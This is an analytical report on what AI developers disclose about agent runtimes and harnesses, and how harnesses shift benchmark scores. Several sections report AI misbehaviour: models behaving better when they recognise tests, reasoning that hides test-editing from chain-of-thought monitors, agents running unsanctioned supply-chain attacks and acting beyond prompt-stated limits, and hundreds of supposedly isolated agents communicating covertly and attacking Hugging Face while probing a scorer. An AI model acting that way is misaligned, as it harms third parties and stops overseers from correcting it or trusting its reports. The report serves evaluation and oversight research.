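Suppose the model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If the share of test cases it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the misbehaviour rate the evaluator measures falls from 4.9% to about 4.0%. The model appears almost a fifth safer, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

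Disclosing the rewards from that run would help explain the rise. Training tasks may have looked artificial, and a model can often score higher by working out what a grader checks. If the awareness rose mainly in environments with crude graders, this explanation would be much better supported. If it rose equally in all environments, a more general cause would be more likely, such as the model getting better at reading its situation. OpenAI could test either idea by repeating the run without the suspect environments. An outsider would need the environments, the code and a lot of computing power to do the same.

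But no account of the rewards would show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, since m and m₀ might be equal. An evaluator can test this by giving the agent the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. For the calendar bug, one form could have a file called `hidden_benchmark_tests` and the other a realistic project history. The evaluator doesn't need to know the rewards to make this comparison, although a description of the training environments would help them choose which signs to remove.

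### Graders and the chain of thought

Evaluators often look for cheating or evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, so it matters whether training encouraged the model to leave them out. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning and deducts points when the model writes that it will edit the tests. The model can avoid the penalty and get the same reward by either no longer editing the tests or no longer writing about it.

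In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If this is right, those graders gave its models no direct incentive to hide what they were doing from their chain of thought. The presence or absence of an admission of cheating there would then be more informative than it would be for a model whose developer had penalised such admissions.

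OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The two statements are compatible, because training can affect the chain of thought without any automated grader reading it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other. A length penalty could count the tokens in the reasoning without examining their content, which would favour terse notes over full sentences. OpenAI's statement about automated graders also doesn't cover human graders, or rule out that Astra picked up a style of reasoning from synthetic data that other models wrote for it.

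A complete list of reward terms would show whether OpenAI used a length penalty, but showing that the penalty caused the change would take a second training run without it. The list would also show what graders rewarded in the reasoning if they read it, which can matter more than whether they read it. For example, a program has to process the whole chain of thought to compute DeepSeek's language term for R1, but the term rewards reasoning in one language, which makes the text easier for a person to follow.

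Until such details are available, evaluators should be somewhat cautious about a clean chain of thought from Astra. If they find no mention of cheating in a thousand attempts at coding tasks, the agent may have been honest, or they may have failed to understand what it wrote. They can find out which only by examining what the agent did to the code and the test files.

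## Disclosing the runtime of a deployed agent

The same model might rewrite the calendar library's tests in one company's coding agent and be unable to open them in another's, because the runtime configuration differs. This configuration consists of the harness and the conditions under which it runs the agent. A developer settles the architecture, training data and rewards before releasing a model, but the runtime configuration can change afterwards with every customer, or even between two runs.

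A disclosure about an agent's runtime may describe the training configuration, in which the model attempts tasks for reward; the test configuration, in which the developer or an outside evaluator measures the model, usually before release; or the served configuration, which customers receive. These can differ for good reasons. A developer may cut off the network during training so that the model can't look up answers, and an evaluator may switch off a safeguard to see what the model attempts without it. The safeguard is back on in the served configuration, and customers may connect the agent to a code repository that nobody used in the tests.

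Testing without the safeguards tends to overstate the harm that customers' agents will do, while leaving out the customers' tools tends to understate it. If a test omits both, readers can't tell from the result alone which error is larger.

OpenAI has disclosed something about the first two versions for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced stricter controls on its internal work with its most capable models, including restricted network and tool access. It also said that monitors read the chain of thought in every agentic use of Astra, including training and evaluation, and can trigger a security review. This is compatible with its statement that automated graders don't see the chain of thought, because a monitor isn't a grader. But if an attempt that a monitor interrupts earns no reward, training will favour reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. A complete account would include how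 OpenAI scores interrupted attempts.

### Agents that several companies assemble

A developer can describe an agent completely only if it controls the whole agent. OpenAI controls nearly all of ChatGPT Agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, it supplies the model and the harness, runs the agent on a virtual computer with limited network access, and requires the user's approval for steps such as checkout payments.

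Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, is more typical of agents sold to companies. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the harness and the templates, and the customer fills in the templates and decides which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run without it. OpenAI can't state in its system card whether a particular Breeze agent asks before it acts, because that was decided by a customer OpenAI may never have heard of.

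Testing every possibility in advance isn't feasible either. Ten optional tools that a customer can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and memory settings add more. Stored memories can also make results misleading. If a calendar agent stored its successful fix yesterday, a pass today is weak evidence that it can find the bug. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) points out that ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot use the same underlying models but produce substantially different outputs, because Copilot automatically adds context from the user's project.

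A model-level card is still useful for facts that carry over between harnesses, such as how often the model refuses a plainly harmful request, but it is a poor basis for approving a finished agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on the card may get false assurance, because nobody in the chain is clearly responsible for the whole agent.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

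Most of the systematic evidence on what developers disclose about agents comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, consulted two experts on the Chinese market, and kept 30 agents. Each agent had to work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a broad goal, change things in its environment and handle different kinds of task. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that works without programming skills. Either the agent had to be popular or its developer had to be important, for example worth at least a billion dollars. The 30 agents are 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

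For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other agents, and safety. Seven of the researchers divided the work by field rather than by agent, so that the same person judged a given question for every agent. At least one colleague checked each answer. The researchers disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields. That rate is much lower than the one in ten for the transparency index, but it is easier to agree with an existing answer than to arrive at the same one separately. A language model with web search then looked for errors, and people checked its suggestions.

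The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts. About 23% replied, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. Most of these gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Outside that category, only 8% of fields were empty.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | No public information |
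|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Business platform | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

The count of 135 empty safety fields slightly overstates how much developers left out. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and the team found incidents or security concerns for only eight agents. For the other 22, an empty field may mean that nothing had gone wrong. Even if all 22 are among the 135, developers left more than half of the other 210 safety fields empty.

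Individual fields are more informative than the total. Developers documented a sandbox (an isolated space in which the agent runs) or something similar for nine agents, and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25. According to *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index's summary of its method and findings, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

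The count of four may be too high. Staufer and colleagues count all four agents as having agent-specific system cards, but in a case study of ChatGPT Agent they name only that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated ones. Their full entry for Claude Code refers to sections on misuse and tool use in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Those sections report tests of the model with tools, so counting them is defensible, but a buyer who wants an evaluation of the product with its actual permissions would probably count only two.

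The Index's biggest limit is its reliance on documentation. The researchers tried some interfaces but ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation instead of the code. The Index would therefore count a leaky sandbox as documented if it had a good help page, and would record "none found" for an excellent sandbox that the developer never mentioned.

The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally and those limited to one field, such as pure coding tools. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for more than coding. The team read sources in English and Mandarin. The data stop at 31 December 2025, before the release of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

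### The Harness Card, layer by layer

The Index describes products, but an evaluator also has to describe a particular run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent benchmark score come with a Harness Card, because the harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. The card lists 43 items as the minimum disclosure, grouped into seven layers.

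*Execution* covers where the agent runs, which files and networks it can access, and its limits on time and steps. For the calendar bug, disclosing this layer would show whether the agent could have downloaded the corrected library.

The *Tool* layer covers the list of tools, how the harness describes them to the model, and the format of error messages. An agent that receives "expected 29 days, got 28" has a better chance of fixing the error than one that receives only "error". The layer also covers tools that run in the background, hidden from the model.

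*Context* covers the input the model receives at each step. The items are its maximum length, the order of its contents, how earlier text is shortened or retrieved, the caching policy, and any memory that persists between sessions.

*Scheduling* covers the loop that keeps the agent running: when it stops, how it retries after a failure, whether it hands work to other agents and whether it can go back to an earlier state.

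*Observability* covers what the harness records, and whether someone can investigate a failure afterwards.

*Verification* covers the checks on the agent's output. A harness that runs the library's tests before accepting a patch, and has the agent try again if one fails, will produce more patches that pass, some of them through trial and error.

*Governance* covers permissions, lists of allowed or forbidden actions, limits on side effects, the handling of passwords and other secrets, and the points where a person has to give approval.

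Zhang and colleagues fill in a card for the most elaborate harness in their own experiment, and much of it is precise. The agent gets 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each and 32,000 tokens of context, and the harness retrieves the five most relevant earlier steps by keyword search. However, the governance entry is just "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", which doesn't specify what was on the list, and the longer specification in the appendix repeats the phrase. Neither version states whether the agents had network access, although this is one of the minimum items and the benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions are public. If the card's own designers can leave this out, a company filling it in before a product launch probably will too.

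There is also no minimum item for the text of the system prompt, the number of attempts behind a reported success, or safeguards that the model's developer runs outside the harness, though all three matter a great deal. A company could complete all 43 items accurately for a test with the developer's safety classifiers switched off, and readers would not learn that they were off.

### A card for Claude Code

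Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good product to try the card on because it was the only agent in the Index with information in all eight safety fields, and Staufer and colleagues published its full entry as their sample. The table combines that entry, dated December 2025, with details from Baltes and colleagues. The last column lists items that neither source supplies, though Anthropic's own documentation may include some of them.

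| Layer | Publicly documented | Still to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Works in the user's terminal and can write only to the starting folder and its subfolders; optional sandbox restricts files and network for shell commands | Limits on time and steps |
| Tool | A tool for running shell commands; other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them | Exact tool descriptions; error format |
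| Context | Memory in a hierarchy of text files; display of how much context is in use | Maximum length; method of shortening |
| Scheduling | Editable plans; subagents; questions to the user when needed; a stop control | Automatic stopping and retry rules |
| Observability | Summarised reasoning; to-do list; session transcripts | Whether the transcripts are complete |
| Verification | Nothing specific | Checks on the final patch |
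| Governance | Read-only by default; permission needed to edit files, run commands or read outside the starting folder; optional automatic approval | Handling of passwords and other secrets |

Even the best-documented agent in the Index has gaps in every layer. The largest gaps are in the layers that determine how long the agent works and who checks the result, which matter most for performance. Anthropic discloses the most about permissions, which a cautious customer would ask about first. The pattern is partly due to the Index itself, which has fields for approval and sandboxing but none for retries or checks on a patch.

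Many of the entries are options that the user sets. The user chooses the model, writes the memory files, connects the MCP tools, and decides whether to switch on the sandbox or automatic approval. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a line of the calendar library, but with automatic approval it can plan and carry out many steps alone. Even with good documentation from Anthropic, the report "Claude Code fixed the bug" is incomplete unless the evaluator records which options were on.

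### Reporting rules for researchers

Baltes and 21 colleagues have written more demanding rules for studies in their own field. A check they cite shows why such rules are needed. Of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. The guidelines separate what researchers must report from what they should report.

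| Item | Harness Card | Software-engineering guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and date | No item | Must report |
| Prompts | No item | Must publish, unless confidential |
| Tools | List, description style and error format | Must summarise; should publish the full catalogue |
| Memory and context files | Policy on persistent memory | Must describe; should publish the files |
| Limits on time and steps | Explicit items | Part of a general duty to describe the harness |
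| Human approval | The points where it is needed | Should publish the decisions people made |
| Record of the run | What the harness logs | Should publish the logs |

The most important difference, in the last row, is that a card describes what an agent could do, while a log records what it did. If the calendar agent's card lists a web search tool, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the agent searched for the volunteer's fix. A log of tool calls would quickly show whether it did. Baltes and colleagues want researchers to separate the model's reasoning and output from its tool calls and from its exchanges with people or other agents, so that readers can see where a result came from.

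Logs can't replace the card, though. If the agent never tried to reach the network, its log won't show whether the network was available, and the agent might behave differently in another run. The card is also easier to publish. Logs of work on private code contain the code, so a company may have to remove so much that little of use is left.

The guidelines, like the card, are limited because researchers can report only what they can see, and for a commercial agent that may exclude the system prompt or the tool descriptions. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to acknowledge such gaps and advise them to record the version and date of use, since vendors change their prompts between releases. These steps make a study more honest, but another team still can't reconstruct the agent from it.

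### Astra with its classifiers off

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Astra before its public release in a configuration that ordinary customers don't receive. AISI gave Astra cybersecurity exercises and measured whether the model went beyond them to carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. Other language models simulated everything outside the model under test, so no real system was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for Astra but not for the two older models.

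AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such activity, because it wanted to measure what the model would attempt with nothing in the way. That was the right choice for this question, but it means that Astra's rate of 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often a customer's agent would succeed. If the classifiers block a share *b* of attacks, and the model otherwise behaves the same,

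Rate with classifiers = 29.2% × (1 − b)

To bring the rate below 1% in these scenarios, the classifiers would have to block about 97% of attacks, or more if the agent can retry. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of being blocked and the agent can make up to three attempts. Then 27% of the agents that attempt an attack get through, and the overall rate is about 8%, instead of 3% with a single attempt. To apply AISI's result to the served version, an outsider therefore needs to know the block rate and whether a block ends the session.

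Another difference is that the environment was simulated. If Astra recognised this, it may have behaved better than it would in deployment, or worse because its actions had no real consequences. AISI's result is strong evidence that the model can start such an attack without being asked, but weaker evidence about how often it would do so outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own testing gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so has an interest in the subject, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card includes them. Both rankings may be correct, because the tests may have differed in tasks, instructions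 or safeguards. A card for each test would let readers compare them. Quoting only one ranking can make Astra look much safer or much more dangerous than its predecessor.

### Boundaries that didn't hold

In an earlier exercise, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and the agents had access to the real internet. AISI reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were off, took the other two. Comparing the two models would also require knowing how many of the 122 runs each received. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

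AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and it stressed in a statement quoted by Mobile Europe that no model had escaped from a secure environment. The boundary was in the prompt, which, according to OpenAI, identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. A Harness Card for this test could have been entirely accurate, with "network access: yes" under execution and the forbidden systems under governance. But the card has no item for whether the software enforced the limits or only the prompt stated them, which is what a reader would most need to know. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is now tightening internet access, adding live monitoring, and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model complying with the limits.

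The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a different kind of failure, because the description of the runtime was wrong. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

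A card filled in before that test would presumably have described the agents as isolated. The Index relies on documentation, so it would have recorded the same if it covered internal agents. A better disclosure would add how the developer checked the isolation, for example by trying to reach an outside server or a second agent from inside the environment. The card also describes one agent at a time. It has an item for handing work to other agents, but none for separate runs that can reach each other by accident.

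This affects the statistics as well as the security. Evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent, but if agents share messages, one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others. The 700 of 1,200 therefore doesn't mean that an agent working alone would join such an attack 58% of the time. A benchmark score from agents in contact with one another could be far too high for the same reason. OpenAI has since begun to report on the problem. The table of contents of its Astra system card lists about two pages on unintended communication between agents, and about five on predicting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex.

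### Grades for the five models

These grades are less settled than those for architecture, training data and rewards because facts about runtime are scattered. No entry is graded "none found", because that grade requires a full search of each developer's product documentation.

| Model | Grade on runtime | System prompt | Visible reasoning | Most useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General (provisional) | Not yet determined | Not yet determined | Monitoring and network restrictions inside OpenAI |
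| Claude Opus 5.5 | General (provisional) | Not yet determined | Summarised in Claude Code (2025) | Claude Code's permission rules (2025) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Ungraded | Not yet determined | Not yet determined | Not yet determined |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General (provisional) | Written by whoever hosts the model | Complete when self-hosted | Tool-call format |
| Olmo 3 | Ungraded | Written by whoever hosts the model | Complete when self-hosted | Not yet determined |

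The system prompt has its own column because it can change behaviour without any change to the model, as the safety rules in the claude.ai prompt did for Opus 5. Visible reasoning matters because a summary may omit, for example, the agent's decision to edit the tests. In the Index, Staufer and colleagues found that ten agents provided detailed action traces with a visible chain of thought, while six provided only summarised reasoning.

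For Astra and Argon, the next places to look are OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Both companies had released the source code of these harnesses by the end of 2025, while Claude Code was closed. If the code for the current versions is also public, outsiders can read the retry rules and step limits, which would justify a grade of "specific" for that part of the runtime. The code wouldn't show classifiers that run on the developer's servers.

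Someone who downloads an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro or Olmo 3 and runs the calendar agent on their own machines sets every part of the runtime and can read every token the model writes, so they have little need for the developer to disclose it. But a customer who buys an agent that another company has built on the same model relies on that company to disclose the agent's system prompt, permissions and safeguards.

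## How the harness changes an agent's benchmark score

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, produced both scores by testing the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces old messages in long conversations with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort.

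| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points, and the higher-scoring run cost a third less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

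OpenAI had already found a likely cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. In long games, Sol also lost the record of its early moves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

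A comparison that spread after Astra's launch put Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%. TNW, which had also published it, later noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% with that harness, which makes the gap 55 points instead of 92. Astra is still clearly much better at these games, but Sol would probably have gained a good deal from the Provider Adapter as well.

### The argument for disclosing the harness

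Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, argue that agent scores can't rank models unless the people publishing them disclose the harness. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model and a harness produce an agent's score together.
2. Changing only the harness can move the score by more than the gaps between the models in the ranking.
3. Some harnesses suit some models better than others, so a change of harness can also change the order of the models.
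4. Published scores often come from different harnesses, and readers often can't tell which.

If all four are true, a higher score from an unknown harness doesn't show that the model is better.

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can shift the score by more than the gaps between models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they all used the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it was run in Claude Code instead. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

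But a large effect on scores doesn't necessarily change a ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite scores on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in shared harnesses.

| Model | SWE-Agent (built for coding) | Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% |

Each model scores 34 points lower in the generalist harness than in SWE-Agent, so Claude leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both. But comparing GPT-5 in SWE-Agent with Claude in the generalist harness would put GPT-5 ahead by 12. Even a harness effect that is the same for every model can therefore reverse the ranking when the models are tested in different harnesses.

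Running every model in the same harness doesn't settle their ranking if the harness affects some models more than others. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found such differences in 21,730 runs with nine models (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Zhang and colleagues give a less convincing example, in which a search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and put one model ahead of another. Such a uniform increase can swap two models only if they were almost tied or if only one of them had the tool.

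Good evidence also supports the claim that published scores come from different harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two benchmarks where anyone had tested four or more of their models in the same harness.

I think the argument works, with one qualification that Zhang and colleagues accept.

Disclosure is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison. A reader who learns that two scores come from different harnesses knows not to compare them, but still doesn't know which model is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore want anyone comparing models to hold the harness fixed or vary it systematically.

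### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues also make a bolder claim, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice between models of similar ability. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The minimal harness keeps every step in the history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools, gives structured explanations of errors and retries up to three times. The full harness also checks the agent's work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each model attempted all 100 tasks twice in each harness, for a total of 1,800 attempts. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged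 over the two runs.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| **Variance across harnesses** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1 has a mean of 58.17, and its three scores are 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it. The squares are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, and their average is 29.56. The same calculation for each row and column gives the other values, and the averages are:

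Across harnesses: (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48

Across models: (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37

Dividing one by the other gives the paper's main result, a ratio of 7.8.

The logs suggest how the harness made such a difference even though the model's knowledge stayed the same. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. In the improved harness, they sometimes mistook a failed command, or a test run that selected no tests, for progress. The checks in the full harness caught many of these mistakes before the agent submitted its patch.

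### Main effects and the interaction

The ratio of 7.8 mixes main effects with interactions, which matter differently for a ranking. A main effect is how much a harness or model raises or lowers scores on average. An interaction is how much better or worse a particular pairing of model and harness scores than those two averages predict.

The average score is 53.2 in the minimal harness, 58.0 in the improved one and 63.2 in the full one. The main effect of the harness, measured as the variance of these three averages, is 16.67. The models' averages are much closer together, at 59.0 for GPT-5.4, 58.2 for GLM-5.1 and 57.2 for Kimi K2.6, so the main effect of the model is 0.56.

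If the model and harness did not interact, GLM-5.1 in the full harness would score the overall average of 58.1, plus 0.1 for the model and 5.1 for the harness, or about 63.2. It scored 65.5, which is 2.3 points more than expected. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points less than expected in the same harness. Squaring and averaging the differences for all nine model-harness pairs gives an interaction of 1.81.

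| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Harness main effect | 16.67 | 88% |
| Model main effect | 0.56 | 3% |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 9% |

When one model's score varies across harnesses, part of the variation is the general effect of the harnesses and part is how well each suits that model. The same is true across models in one harness. The interaction is therefore in both of the paper's averages:

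18.48 = 16.67 + 1.81

2.37 = 0.56 + 1.81

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that this happens in any complete grid with equal numbers of runs. Zhang and colleagues use the same labels for two different quantities. Their formula for the total variance separates the main effects from the interaction, but the averages they report don't.

About three-quarters of the 2.37 is interaction. Including it makes the models look more different than they were and the harness look less dominant. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

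For ranking models, the ratio of the interaction to the model main effect, about three, is more useful than 7.8 or 30. The interaction can change the order of models that share a harness, whereas the harness main effect, which is 88% of the variance in this grid, raises or lowers all their scores together. However, the interaction and the model main effect are both small, so chance could easily distort them.

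### How much of the result holds up

The ratio depended heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose models with almost identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed the harnesses to differ. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would have raised the average variance across models from 2.4 to about 77 and reduced the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.23. Leaving out the minimal harness, which was deliberately bare, would instead have reduced the ratio to 3.3.

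Choosing models for their similar scores is partly fair, because the thesis covers only models of similar ability, and people mostly argue about rankings when scores are close. But it makes a small variance across models very likely from the start. The leaderboard's scores also depend on harnesses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so they are imperfect evidence that the models are equally able.

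Chance could also explain the variance between models. Each score comes from 200 attempts, and if those were independent, the standard error would be up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. With independent errors of that size, the scores of three equally good models would have a variance of about 8 on average. The measured variance is only 2.37, so it isn't evidence that the models differ.

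The errors aren't fully independent, though. All three models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered all nine scores together. Comparisons within the grid are therefore probably more precise than 3.5 points suggests. The two runs of each pair also differ by at most one point, which is close for agents that can take 50 steps. But repeating the same 100 tasks is weak evidence of how the models would do on others, and these tasks come from a benchmark that OpenAI considers increasingly contaminated.

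Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on leads of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by that margin in the minimal harness, and Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by the same margin in the improved harness. Both pairs were tied in those harnesses in the first run, so only three reversals appear there. All six appear in the second run.

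The strongest reversal is between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness and led it by five in the full one, with the same order in both runs. GLM-5.1 also overtook GPT-5.4 in the full harness in both runs, but each model's lead over the other was only two or three points.

The finding that the harness affects scores holds despite these objections. Every model's score rose at each step from minimal to full, in both runs, by an average of ten points overall. There is also reasonable evidence that switching harnesses can change the ranking of closely matched models, though most of it comes from GLM-5.1. The ratio of 7.8 describes these nine pairs on these 100 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it's universal.

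How much the harness matters relative to the model depends on which models are compared. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' ratio ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across four kinds of task, so the model mattered more than the harness in all of them. With only three of the five models, however, the ratio for finding facts in long patient histories rose to 1.45, so the harness mattered more.

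The largest piece of contrary evidence comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model both in a shared harness and in its developer's own. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects. A wide range of model effects was to be expected, because the models included both flagships and small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 nano. Harness effects with a fifth of that range could still reorder two flagships. The study supports the ordinary view that a much better model wins in almost any harness, which Zhang and colleagues don't deny.

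The harness can also have a large effect in particular cases even when its average effect is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the harness had a small main effect in its safety tests, but the interaction between harness and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large. For one DeepSeek model on a test of truthfulness, the harness made a difference of 47.5 points.

### Why models respond differently

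The harness often affects whether an agent answers at all more than how good its answers are. Wang and colleagues compared harnesses across ten combinations of model and task type, where the tasks were either clinical calculations or finding facts in patient histories. In eight of the ten, average scores on questions that the agent answered in every harness differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 percentage points. In the ZeroClaw harness, one model reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, but it usually produced an answer in Codex or Claude Code.

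The researchers then built a simple harness and removed one component at a time. Without a planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier on browser tasks. Its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63, and its score fell by 0.18. Qwen3.6's score on the same tasks did not clearly change. Including a planning tool in a benchmark's harness would therefore favour GPT-OSS-120B, even though both models had the same tool.

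The harness normally listed every tool for the model. When Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function instead, both models tended to find a tool and then call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the calculation tasks, Qwen3.6 used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. A harness that hides tools in this way penalises any model that tends to call them directly.

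### One fixed harness for every model

The simplest remedy is to test every model in the same harness, which removes the most obvious source of unfairness with little extra work. An evaluator needs only one new set of runs for each new model, and no company gains an advantage by hiring more engineers to improve its harness. Epoch AI says a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, is usually sufficient for comparing models. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve its games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

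Testing every model in the same harness can still put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them in a condition OpenAI didn't train them for. A rival's models would lose less if they were trained to write thorough notes. The resulting ranking is valid for that harness, but not necessarily for any other.

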